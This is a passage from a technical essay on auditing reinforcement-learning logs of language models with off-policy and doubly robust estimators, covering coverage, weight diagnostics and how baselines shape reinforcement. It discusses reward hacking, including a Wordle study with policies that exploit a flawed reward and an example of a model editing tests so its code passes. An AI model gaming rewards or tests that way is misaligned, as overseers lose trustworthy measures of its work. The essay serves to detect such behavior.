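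Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance further, at the expense of some bias, by self-normalizing the weights at each step. They compared this weighted version with other estimators on a four-by-four grid and two small problems of their own design. It always had the lowest error of the methods that use importance weights, and in one setup on the grid, every other method's error was more than ten times as large.

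On Thomas and Brunskill's ModelWin problem, however, predictions alone were more accurate than the doubly robust estimate. Outcomes there are random, so residuals remain even when the predictions are perfect, and uneven weights magnify them. They therefore propose another estimator, MAGIC, which blends predictions and weighting according to their estimated errors. In most tests, it came close to the better of the two.

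### Fitting the outcome model to reduce variance

Farajtabar and colleagues choose the outcome model that minimizes the variance of the final estimate, rather than the average prediction error as in ordinary regression. If the target policy always shows the behavior, their method weights each squared residual by (1 − p)/p². In the easy-and-hard example, that weight is 0.31 on easy prompts and 20 on hard ones, where the correction multiplies each residual by five.

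Suppose the outcome model can make only one prediction for all prompts. The usual fit to responses with the behavior gives 0.85, while the fit that minimizes variance gives 0.48, close to the success rate on hard prompts. With correct rates, using 0.48 instead of 0.85 reduces the variance of the estimated success rate by 28%, to within about 4% of what a correct outcome model would achieve. Although 0.48 is a poor prediction for most of the recorded responses, its errors on them add little variance.

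Farajtabar and colleagues tested this on classification datasets, where they could compute the right answer. For handwritten digits with a logging policy that chose labels at random, the error was 0.031 with the standard doubly robust fit and 0.014 with the new one. On ModelWin with 512 episodes, the new estimator's error was 0.67, which was lower than the standard doubly robust estimator's 0.90 but much higher than the 0.06 from predictions alone.

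### Errors that two models don't fix

Even if both models are exact, the estimate can be wrong because the detector mislabels some cases. The earlier detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. With correct predictions and rates for the *flagged* behavior, the estimated effect in the example would be 0.08 instead of 0.10, even if the detector's errors were unrelated to the reward.

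Doubly robust estimates also cannot correct for a confounder missing from both models. If the log had no information about difficulty, the pooled rates and success rates would be correct for the available data, and the estimate would be 0.40. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem in records of deployed models. For example, people who like concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its answers higher. The paper's solution requires both a small experiment that assigns models at random and a way to rerun each model on stored prompts. The large usage log only makes the estimates more precise.

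RL logs are better in this respect, because users don't choose which model answers and the log can contain everything the model saw. The remaining risk comes from what the auditor leaves out. Double robustness also doesn't separate a behavior from the traits that accompany it.

If the log contains no responses of the relevant kind, there are no residuals to correct the predictions. The problem also arises when such responses are rare. In a simulation with 1,000 labeled responses, *OTROPE* finds that when the logging and target policies overlap little, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the correction almost disappears and the prediction errors remain. It proposes instead choosing weights that make the labeled responses resemble the target policy's responses in an embedding. That can work if responses with similar embeddings have similar prediction errors, but a wrong sign that makes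 a mathematical solution fail may barely change its embedding.

Changing the odds of a behavior keeps the weights moderate but weakens the doubly robust guarantee. The new rate depends on p(x), so a correct outcome model is no longer enough to make the estimate correct. In the earlier 30% example, doubling the odds raised the expected reward to 0.638. An auditor who believed the rate was 50% would compute a new rate of 67% instead of 46%, and would report an expected reward of 0.70 even if the outcome model's predictions were perfect.

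The best-known warning about doubly robust estimates concerns the case where both models are slightly wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated surveys of 1,000 people in which half the answers were missing and the true average was 210. Four variables determined the answers and who gave them, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables. Models fitted to the distorted versions looked reasonable, and their fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

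| Estimator | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Outcome model alone, wrong | 1.72 |
| Self-normalized weighting alone, wrong | 12.10 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model wrong | 1.75 |
| Doubly robust, only the propensities wrong | 1.49 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 157.21 |

The estimator performs as expected when one of its two models is correct, but when both are wrong it does far worse than the wrong outcome model alone. A few enormous weights cause the most extreme errors, but the median error was also larger, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for the outcome model. The root-mean-square error grew with more data, and was only 12.96 with 200 people.

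A reply, *Comment* (2007), attributes the result to highly variable weights and cites earlier warnings that an outcome model alone may be preferable in such cases. Kang and Schafer also found that normalizing the weights helped. Their simulation is therefore weak evidence against doubly robust estimates in general, but it matters for behaviors with rates near 0 or 1, where the weights are most sensitive to errors. An auditor should report the predictions, the weighted estimate and the combined estimate. A combined estimate far outside the range of the other two would be a reason to distrust the weights.

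### Training objectives and audits

Researchers who apply doubly robust formulas to language models have mainly used them for training. Lin and colleagues start from texts that readers have rated and use the formula to estimate the average rating a new policy would receive. They then adjust the policy to raise that estimate. To test the method's robustness, they fitted the outcome model to ratings with the sign reversed. A method that used only this outcome model produced significantly worse texts, as judged by GPT-4, but the doubly robust method did not get worse. With the correct ratings from the same dataset, weighting alone beat the doubly robust method. Lin and colleagues suggest that the ratings were hard to predict, so the outcome model may have added noise.

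In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a target policy's response to one from the logging policy, which generated the data. Their data are comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses. In a test on movie reviews, the true rate was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the logging policy wrong by substituting a model without fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error became small with enough data if either the preference model or the logging policy was right. With both wrong, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

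Xu and colleagues then trained models to maximize this estimate. On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4o judge preferred their model's output to that of seven competing methods 57.5% to 98.5% of the time. These win rates are evidence that the objective trains good summarizers, but it could do so even if the estimates behind it were inaccurate.

That difference affects how much bias is tolerable. Training needs a direction that improves the policy, and developers can test the finished model. Xu and colleagues therefore limit large weights to keep training stable. In an audit, the estimate is the result, and limiting the weights can make it badly wrong. If the auditor in the easy-and-hard example had exact rates and an outcome model that ignored difficulty, capping the weights at 2 would change the estimate from 0.10 to 0.34. The cap makes the weights wrong, so only a correct outcome model could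 keep the estimate accurate.

Nobody appears to have published a doubly robust audit of a language model's RL logs. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), despite its similar title, presents a test of whether a particular prompt was in the training set. The test samples four to eight responses from the models before and after RL, then compares their rewards and token probabilities.

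*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, is closer in purpose. It advises developers to save every rollout with its separate rewards and behavior flags, so that they can use old runs to answer new questions. Those records would supply r and b in the formula. An auditor would still have to estimate the behavior rates and fit the outcome model, and no test on a real run has yet shown how accurate either must be.

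## When the logs cannot answer

Every estimate of a target policy depends on which responses the logging policy produced. If the target would mostly give responses of a kind the log barely contains, the auditor has little to reweight, and an outcome model has to extrapolate. *Coverage* is the extent to which the log contains the kinds of response the target policy would give. The effective sample size (ESS) measures only how evenly the weights spread over the logged responses, so it does not measure coverage.

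### Even weights over the wrong responses

Suppose a log has 5,000 responses to coding tasks, and in ten of them the model edits the tests so that its code passes. The auditor wants to estimate the average reward of a target policy that does this half the time and otherwise behaves like the logging policy. The ten responses each get a weight of 250 and the rest get about 0.5, so the effective sample size (ESS) is about 40, a useful warning that the estimate depends on very few responses. But if the auditor caps the weights at 2 to make the estimate more stable, the ESS rises to about 4,900, or 98% of the log. The log still has only ten examples of test editing, and they now supply 0.8% of the total weight when they should supply half.

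Resampling has a similar effect. Elvira and colleagues point out that if an auditor draws responses from the log in proportion to their weights and then counts every draw equally, the ESS is at its maximum even if every draw is a copy of the same response.

Pooling rollouts from several checkpoints can also hide poor coverage. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) notes that when samples come from several distributions, the weights can look balanced even if many of those distributions cover the same region. Its alternative measure estimates how many of the distributions contribute something distinct, so twenty neighboring checkpoints might count as little more than one.

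Self-normalized estimates can look precise and still be wrong when the log has too few rollouts. Suppose the target's log-weights cluster around their average. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with far fewer than the roughly exp(KL) rollouts needed, almost every logged response has a weight below some threshold, while most of the target's own responses have weights above it. An auditor who uses the log to estimate how often the target's responses fall below that threshold will almost certainly get 100%, although the true share is small.

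### A bound on precision

*Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a lower limit on the standard error that poor coverage causes. Let T be a set of responses that are typical of the target policy, α the probability that the target gives a response in T, and β the probability that the logging policy does. With n logged responses,

standard error ≥ σ_T · α/√(βn) · √(1 + χ²).

Here σ_T is the smallest random variation in the reward for any fixed response in T, such as when a judge scores the same text differently on different days. The term χ² measures how much the weights vary within T and is zero if they are all equal.

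The bound follows from the size of the weights. Responses in T make up a share β of the log but must represent a share α of the target's responses, so their average weight is α/β. Their mean squared weight is at least (α/β)², so they add at least β · (α/β)² = α²/β to the average squared weight over the whole log. If the weights vary within T, this contribution grows by the factor 1 + χ². The squared weights multiply the variance of the reward, so dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

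In the test-editing example, let T be the responses that edit tests, so α is 0.5 and β is 0.002. If a judge's scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is at least 0.03. Equivalently, the ESS within T can't exceed βn, the expected number of logged responses in T, which is ten here regardless of the ESS of the whole log.

Behavior-level weights change only how often a behavior occurs. With these weights, χ² is zero on a given prompt when T contains all the responses with one label. Coverage then depends only on how often that label appears in the log.

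The bound has two gaps that affect audits of RL runs. First, a scoring program that gives a response the same score every time has σ_T = 0, so the bound is zero even though poor coverage still makes the estimate less precise. If rewards are 0 or 1, the same reasoning applies to the *rewarded* responses in T. If every response that edits the tests passes, the ordinary weighted estimate in the example has a standard error of at least 0.16.

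Second, the proof assumes exact weights. Capped or smoothed weights can give a standard error below the bound, but they add bias, as the cap of 2 did above.

### Stored responses against fresh ones

*Causal Judge Evaluation* also compares these methods on real responses. The team took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Two others used the same model, one with a new random seed and one with a different system prompt. The last two were the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality responses.

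The team treated GPT-5's quality scores as the ground truth. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response, and the team calibrated its scores against a sample of GPT-5's. They then compared 13 estimators at several sample sizes, with 50 random seeds for each combination.

The raw weights for whole responses were almost useless, so the team stabilized them by fitting each weight to the response's judge score, which gave responses with similar scores similar weights.

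| Target policy | Raw ESS share | ESS share after stabilizing | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The last column is the paper's measure of coverage, an estimate of β. A response counts as typical if its average surprisal per token under the target is within a cutoff that 90% of the target's own responses meet. The paper recommends against relying on logs alone when coverage is below 70%, a threshold chosen for about 5,000 prompts and quality differences of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

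Stabilizing the weights raised the ESS from under 1% to over 80% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy, but it did not make the estimates useful for choosing between policies. With stabilized weights, the estimates ranked 47.1% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Scoring fresh responses from each policy with the calibrated judge ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly.

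The doubly robust estimator reached 94.1% accuracy, but it also used fresh responses, so this result doesn't show that the logs helped. The estimator added a correction from the logged responses, and when that correction used raw weights, accuracy fell to 79.1%.

The high ESS also limited what the stabilized estimates could detect. When weights average 1, the weighted average reward equals the plain average plus the covariance of weight and reward, so the two averages can't differ by more than the product of the weight and reward standard deviations. For the unhelpful policy, an ESS share of 84.6% means the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. Its estimate therefore could not fall more than 0.43 reward standard deviations below the logging policy's average, however bad its answers were.

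This probably also explains why stabilized weights had a typical error of only 0.025, about the same as fresh sampling. That number excludes the unhelpful policy. If the remaining policies were of similar quality, estimating each at roughly the logging policy's average would produce small errors but no useful ranking.

In a simulation from the same paper, the team isolated the effect of response length by generating sequences of 25 to 400 tokens with exactly known probabilities. They tested three sizes of difference between the policies. For the two larger differences, the share of logged sequences typical of the target policy fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error from fresh sampling stayed near 0.01 at every length.

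The reward in this simulation depended only on the first token, and the tokens were independent. Weighting by the first token alone would therefore have given an unbiased estimate whose error did not grow with response length. The estimate failed because it weighted all 400 tokens, 399 of which had no effect on the reward.

### When the probabilities themselves are wrong

The policy that differed only in its random seed should have had a weight of 1 on every response and an ESS of 100%. Its raw ESS was 26.2%, so the probabilities must have been wrong. The team had computed them by running saved text through a commercial hosting service. It suspects the errors came from differences in how the text was split into tokens, computations that varied between calls, and rounding. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, an ESS of 26% would correspond to a standard deviation of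 about 1.2, enough to change a typical response's weight by a factor of about three.

The experiment therefore had two problems, poor coverage and unreliable probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate them.

RL logs can have the same errors because the sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same text. If the auditor computes the target policy's probabilities with a program other than the original sampler, that difference affects the importance weights. Correcting each token's probability only partly fixes this. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this correction doesn't account for how likely the preceding text was.

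*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities for each token during GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B. The average gap was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In an example from Qwen3-8B, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, with the same weights, gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break.

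Small errors in token log-probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Even if the two policies were identical, the ESS share would be 67% at 1,000 tokens and 1.8% at 10,000. Behavior-level weights avoid this problem because they don't use token probabilities.

The mismatch also affects what the model learns. The team built a sampler whose probabilities exactly matched the trainer's and compared it with vLLM. In the first ten steps of training on school mathematics problems with vLLM, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to their advantage. With the matched sampler, every token's log-probability moved in the expected direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that each recorded advantage moved its token's probability in the intended direction.

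Averages over a batch may not reveal the problem. In one of the team's runs, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities itself. The usual measures of divergence between the old and new policies stayed close to those of the matched run for about 700 steps, although reward was already falling during that time.

### A test with reward-hacking policies

The experiments on chatbot answers do not show whether the logs of a well-behaved policy can help identify one that exploits its reward. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a study from August 2026, examines this using the word game Wordle, in which the player has up to six guesses at a hidden word. Green tiles mark correct letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place.

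The researcher used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, and limited the game to 156 words so that he or she could calculate the probability of every guess exactly. The researcher fine-tuned the model on a scripted player's moves, trained it further with GRPO, and used the result as the logging policy. This policy played 2,000 logged games, choosing a random word 15% of the time so that every word had some chance of being chosen.

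A policy counted as hacking if its flawed reward rose while a truer score, based on solving games quickly, fell. The main flawed reward overvalued yellow tiles. Seven attempts to produce such a policy with GRPO failed, including one without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the sixth, the model began to prolong games to collect tiles but had stopped by the end of training.

The researcher therefore built the hackers by distillation, fine-tuning the model on the moves of a script that collected yellow tiles. The subtlest hacker solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but its truer score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer to solve many of them.

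The table compares estimates from the log with the flawed reward that each policy earned when it played.

| Target policy | ESS share | Estimated reward | Actual reward | Guesses the logging policy made almost only at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation on the logging policy | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 5% |
| Sixth GRPO attempt, not hacking | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 2% |
| Degraded policy, worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
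| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |

For the three policies with an ESS share above the study's threshold of 0.05, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the actual rewards. Below the threshold, two estimates were correct to three decimal places and one was off by 0.12. An auditor who did not know the actual rewards could not have told which estimates were accurate.

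The hacker that solved more games also shows why the average weight is worth checking. No game in its log had a weight above 64, yet its ESS was below ten games. This is possible only if the weights averaged less than about 0.32, rather than the expected 1. The log was therefore missing many of the games this policy would typically play, even though random exploration made every game possible.

All three hackers had an ESS share of 0.00, but the much better player had only 0.03, so a low share can indicate either hacking or real improvement. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows a similar decline when a model writes N answers and a scoring function picks the best. On school mathematics problems, the ESS fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. Strong selection for a reward moves a policy away from the behavior in its old logs, whether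 or not the reward is sound.

To separate hacking from distance alone, the researcher compared the hacker that solved more games to a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. The study tested six diagnostics: the ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight on the top 1% of games, the largest weight, the variance of the weights, and the reward estimate itself. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking only if it tracked the gap between the flawed reward and the truer score clearly more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights.

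None of the six passed. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in magnitude, but passing required 0.50. Even that result is doubtful, because the study had to estimate the gap with the same unreliable weights.

The last column of the table is more promising. It gives the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would hardly ever make except by random exploration, so it measures coverage. The share was at most 5% for the harmless and improved policies and at least 12% for the degraded and hacking ones. But it might not separate them if a hacking policy exploited its reward with ordinary words or an honest policy favored unusual ones, and the study tested neither case.

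Each evaluation used a single seed, and a single run can mislead. An earlier policy was classified as a hacker after its truer score fell by 0.051, but the researcher withdrew it when two repetitions gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The hackers also all exploited the same flawed reward. Policies that learn to hack during RL might differ from these distilled ones, perhaps by staying closer to the logging policy's behavior.

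More exploration doesn't always solve the coverage problem. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests similar estimators on decisions about who should receive a limited resource. Making the logging policy less random hardly reduced overlap when its preferences agreed with the target policy's, but when they disagreed, the share of test settings with a typical bias above 10% rose from 8% to 32%.

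### Sampling again from the checkpoints

These results support an objection to using off-policy estimation. An auditor who has the checkpoints can sample new responses from any of them and grade those, which requires no importance weights and avoids the coverage problem. This is the better way to measure how often the finished model flatters or how a working grader scores it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends fresh sampling as the default for the same reason.

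However, fresh responses need a grader, and the original may no longer be available. The human raters may have moved on, the company that ran the judge model may have withdrawn it, or the websites an agent searched may have changed. The auditor then needs a substitute, which can introduce its own errors. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a cheap judge used without calibration ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, but its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true quality score.

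Calibrating the substitute against the original grader's scores helps, but the calibration may not hold for a different policy. In the experiment, it held for the three ordinary target policies but overestimated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper suggests checking for such errors with about 50 to 200 original-grader scores for each new policy, which is impossible once that grader is gone.

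The logged rewards may then be the only scores left from the original grader. An auditor could fit a substitute grader to the rewards from some checkpoints and test it on the others. This would show whether the substitute stays accurate across the changes that occurred during the run, but not whether it can accurately score a behavior that never appeared in the log.

Running an agent also requires its tools and their data, and an untrusted model can do damage with real tools. Logs can help here, as the degraded Wordle policy shows on a small scale. The estimate from old games correctly showed that it would earn less than the logging policy, so a developer could have rejected it without letting it play.

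Checkpoints can be missing too. By default, verl saves no intermediate checkpoints. If a run saves one every hundred steps, an auditor can't sample from the models in between, but the rollouts from those steps may still be on disk.

The strongest reason to keep the logs is that they contain the responses the run learned from. Fresh samples show what a checkpoint tends to do and how a grader tends to score it, but the updates depended on particular responses and their advantages, including any lucky draws, temporary grader failures and critic errors. The covariance score directly measures the push from those recorded responses. It involves no target policy, so it doesn't need importance weights, and poor coverage of other policies can't distort it.

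Suppose a harmless verbal tic appears in ten of the 1,000 rollouts in one training step, and responses succeed half the time with or without it. In about 5% of such steps, eight or more of those ten will succeed by chance, and the update will reinforce the tic. Grading thousands of fresh responses from the same checkpoint would show that the reward doesn't favor the tic, but not that this step had reinforced it. An auditor who also has the training log could find the reinforcement there and use the fresh responses to check whether it came from the grader or from luck.

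## When a baseline is neutral and when it is not

An auditor who finds a positive covariance score needs to know whether the baseline could have produced it. A baseline can't change the average update if it depends only on the prompt or the text so far and the model trains on its own fresh responses. If either condition fails, the baseline can reinforce or suppress behaviors for reasons unrelated to the reward.

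### Why the baseline drops out

On a prompt x, a baseline c(x) contributes −c(x) · E[∇ log π(y | x)] to the expected update. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π/π, so

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so changing the weights can't change the sum. The average that the baseline multiplies is therefore zero, and the baseline drops out. The same steps work for a single token, because next-token probabilities also sum to 1. A baseline for that token may therefore depend on everything the model has written before it. The proof doesn't require separate parameters for each response, so it holds for real networks.

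The baseline is meant to reduce noise. Suppose a policy gives response A with probability 0.3 and response B with probability 0.7, and the grader awards them 11 and 10 points. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A's logit is 0.7 when the model samples A and −0.3 when it samples B. Without a baseline, sampling A moves the logit by 7.7 and sampling B moves it by −3.0, for an average of 0.21. With the expected reward of 10.3 as the baseline, the movements are 0.49 and 0.09, and the average is still 0.21. The standard deviation falls from 4.9 to 0.18, so without the baseline the trainer would need about 700 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

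### The estimator behind each gradient

Huang and Jiang's link between policy gradients and importance sampling gives another way to see this, and it extends to more complicated training rules. To derive their result for the per-step estimate, take an episode with rewards r₁ to r_T. The estimated reward of a nearby policy is

V̂ = Σₜ ρ₁ρ₂···ρₜ · rₜ,

where ρₖ is the new probability of the k-th action divided by its old one. Now change one of the model's weights by a small amount ε. Each ratio becomes approximately 1 + εgₖ, where gₖ is the derivative of that action's log-probability. Multiplying the ratios and dropping terms in ε² gives

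ρ₁ρ₂···ρₜ ≈ 1 + ε(g₁ + ... + gₜ).

The estimate therefore changes by ε · Σₜ (g₁ + ... + gₜ) · rₜ. Dividing by ε and collecting the terms for each action gives the derivative,

Σₖ gₖ · (rₖ + ... + r_T).

This is the plain policy gradient, in which each action gets credit for the rewards from its own step onward.

The baseline cₜ is a prediction that uses only what came before action t, with c_{T+1} = 0. Adding it to the estimate replaces each reward rₜ with rₜ − cₜ + cₜ₊₁ and puts c₁ at the front. The estimate stays unbiased because each ratio averages 1 given the text before it, so every prediction cancels on average. In the derivative, most of the predictions cancel exactly, leaving rₖ + ... + r_T − cₖ as the credit for action k.

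Huang and Jiang work through five such pairs.

| Estimate of a nearby policy's reward | What multiplies each action's gradient | Is the estimate unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory importance sampling | All rewards in the episode | Yes |
| Per-step importance sampling | Rewards from that step onward | Yes |
| Per-step with a baseline | Those rewards minus a prediction from before the action | Yes |
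| Doubly robust | Those rewards, adjusted for the predicted luck of later actions, minus a prediction for the action itself (a separate correction term is added) | Yes |
| Actor-critic | The critic's value for the action | Not in general |

If an estimator is unbiased for every target policy, its derivative is also unbiased. The estimator's average equals the true reward at every policy, so the two have the same slope.

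The doubly robust gradient has the lowest variance if its predictions are good. On CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, its variance was more than 60% lower than the plain gradient's at every tested stage of training. Its variance was also lower than that of a gradient with an ordinary baseline. The method takes more computation because it needs a model of the environment to simulate extra episodes.

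Unlike the other rows, the actor-critic row has an estimate that contains only the critic's predictions and no recorded rewards, so any error in those predictions can reinforce or discourage a behavior.

An auditor can use this correspondence to check an unfamiliar training rule. If the rule is the derivative of an unbiased estimator, its average push comes from the reward alone. If the estimator is biased, the rule needs a closer look, but its push isn't necessarily wrong. For example, the self-normalized estimate is biased, yet its derivative is a policy gradient with the batch's average reward as the baseline. With n rollouts of one prompt, the expected value of that derivative is 1 − 1/n times the true gradient, so it is slightly too small but has the right direction.

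### Centering the behavior label

A prompt-level baseline does not change the average update, but it can greatly change the measured update if the measurement takes a natural but careless shortcut, which is to average b times the advantage without subtracting the behavior rate p(x) from b. In the example of easy and hard prompts, the average reward is 0.93 on easy prompts, 0.37 on hard ones and 0.65 overall.

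| Baseline | Average of b · A | Average of (b − p(x)) · A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.016 |
| 0.65 on every prompt | 0.100 | 0.016 |
| 0.93 on easy prompts, 0.37 on hard ones | 0.016 | 0.016 |

By the proof above, training would put the same pressure on the behavior in all three cases, but only the right-hand column reflects this. The 0.100 in the second row is the misleading pooled covariance again, because a global baseline does not remove differences in prompt difficulty from the advantages.

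Subtracting each prompt's average from the advantages would also work, as the doubly protected version of the score showed. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for training gradients, which allows centering either the reward or the gradient of the log-probability. It adds that the average must be taken over the distribution the data were sampled from, which is another reason to compute p(x) separately for each checkpoint.

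The auditor can estimate p(x) from the group itself or from fresh samples. If p(x) is the share of the group's responses that show the behavior, a baseline cancels exactly, even in a single group. If p(x) comes from fresh samples, the baseline cancels only on average. Suppose seven of eight responses to an easy prompt show the behavior, when the expected share is 80%. A global baseline of 0.65 leaves an extra 0.28 in the advantage of every response in that group. This adds 0.28 × (0.875 − 0.8) = 0.021 to the group's score, which is more than the reward's average push of 0.016. The actual update did favor the behavior by chance, and fresh samples let the auditor detect this. The group's own share is better for learning what the reward does on average.

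### Splitting the score

The same reasoning lets an auditor divide the covariance score into a part from the reward and a part from the advantage estimator:

E[(b − p)A] = E[(b − p)r] + E[(b − p)(A − r)].

The last term is the score recomputed using A − r, the advantage minus the reward. If the trainer only subtracted a prompt-level baseline, A − r is the same for every response to a prompt, and this term averages zero. A value much further from zero than chance would produce means that something else in the training procedure reinforced or discouraged the behavior.

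For example, suppose 30% of responses contain a caveat and the grader's score does not depend on caveats. If errors in a critic make the advantages of those responses 0.05 higher than the rewards justify, the reward part is zero and the estimator part is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0105. Changing the grader would not fix this because the error is in the critic. When several graders contribute to the reward, the reward part is the sum of each grader's covariance multiplied by that grader's weight.

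Two features of real training recipes complicate the interpretation. Some trainers rescale the advantages, which makes the estimator part nonzero even if the rescaling only magnifies the reward's effect. The auditor can handle this by applying the same rescaling to the reward before splitting the score. Some trainers include the penalty for drifting from the reference model in the advantage, so its effect appears in the estimator part. If the trainer adds the penalty as a separate term in the loss, its effect appears in neither part.

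### Baselines that depend on the response

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the response itself. A baseline c(x, y) contributes −E[c(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)] to the expected update, which equals −∇E[c(x, y)] and is generally not zero. The trainer has to add ∇E[c(x, y)] back to keep the update unbiased.

In the earlier 30% example, the covariance score is 0.063. Suppose the baseline exactly predicts the success rates, 0.8 for responses with the behavior and 0.5 for those without it. The advantages then average zero in both groups, so the score drops to zero. The correction term restores the missing 0.063, but it is a separate gradient and does not appear in the advantages. An auditor who had only the logged advantages would conclude that training did not reinforce the behavior.

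Researchers proposed action-dependent baselines because better predictions should reduce variance further. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined the code behind several such methods and found that some of it did not match the published mathematics. The code for two of them, Q-Prop and IPG, divided the advantages by their standard deviation but not the correction term. This made both implementations biased, although the papers presented the methods as unbiased.

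A mistake like that can erase a behavior's reinforcement. In the 30% example, suppose the baseline overestimates the reward gap as 0.6 instead of 0.3. The advantages then contribute 0.21 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.063 and the correction contributes 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.126, which gives the right total of 0.063. The standard deviation of these advantages is about 0.49. If the trainer divides the advantages by it but leaves the correction unscaled, the advantages contribute −0.128 and the total becomes about −0.002.

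Tucker and colleagues repaired Q-Prop by rescaling both terms and compared it with the original code over ten random seeds. On two simulated robots, the repaired version did about as well as TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method with an ordinary baseline, and the original, biased version beat both. On CartPole, all three performed nearly the same. The gains originally attributed to lower variance therefore came from the bias.

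The code for Stein control variates, another method of this type, had a different problem. It fitted the baseline to a batch and then used that baseline to compute the update from the same batch. A flexible enough network can memorize the batch's rewards, which leaves every advantage close to zero. Cross-fitting prevents the same failure in doubly robust estimates. GRPO's group average has a slight version of this problem, because each response's own reward is part of its baseline.

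### Rollouts from another policy

Neutrality also requires that the responses come from the policy the trainer is updating, which is rarely exactly true. PPO takes repeated steps on one batch, the sampler and trainer don't match exactly, and in asynchronous systems a long agent episode may finish many updates after it began.

Sheng and colleagues show what the baseline does in this situation. Let π_old be the policy that wrote the rollouts and π_new the model that trains on them. The reward is 0 or 1, and the baseline is the average reward V on the prompt. The expected update is then proportional to

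E_old[(r − V) · ∇ log π_new(y | x)].

The baseline's share of this is −V · E_old[∇ log π_new]. The divergence between the two policies is KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = E_old[log π_old − log π_new], and only the last part changes with the new model's weights. Its gradient is therefore −E_old[∇ log π_new], which means that the baseline contributes

+V · ∇KL(π_old ‖ π_new).

Following this gradient increases the divergence, so the baseline pushes the model away from the policy that generated the rollouts. By the same steps, the reward contributes −V · ∇KL(π⁺ ‖ π_new), which pulls the model toward π⁺, the distribution of the old policy's correct responses. When π_old and π_new are identical, KL(π_old ‖ π_new) is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and the baseline is neutral again.

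*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) had already proved a version of this result for any constant baseline and any rewards. A positive baseline pushes the model away from the old policy, and a negative one pulls it closer.

For a single behavior, let p_old and p_new be its rates under the two policies. The push on it is

E_old[(b − p_new)A] = Cov_old(b, A) + (p_old − p_new) · E_old[A].

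*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) splits the training gradient in the same way and calls the two terms "signal" and "drift". The drift term does not depend on whether the behavior affects the reward. If the baseline equals the average reward on the prompt, E_old[A] is zero and the drift disappears for the response as a whole. The push away from the old policy and the pull toward its correct responses then offset each other.

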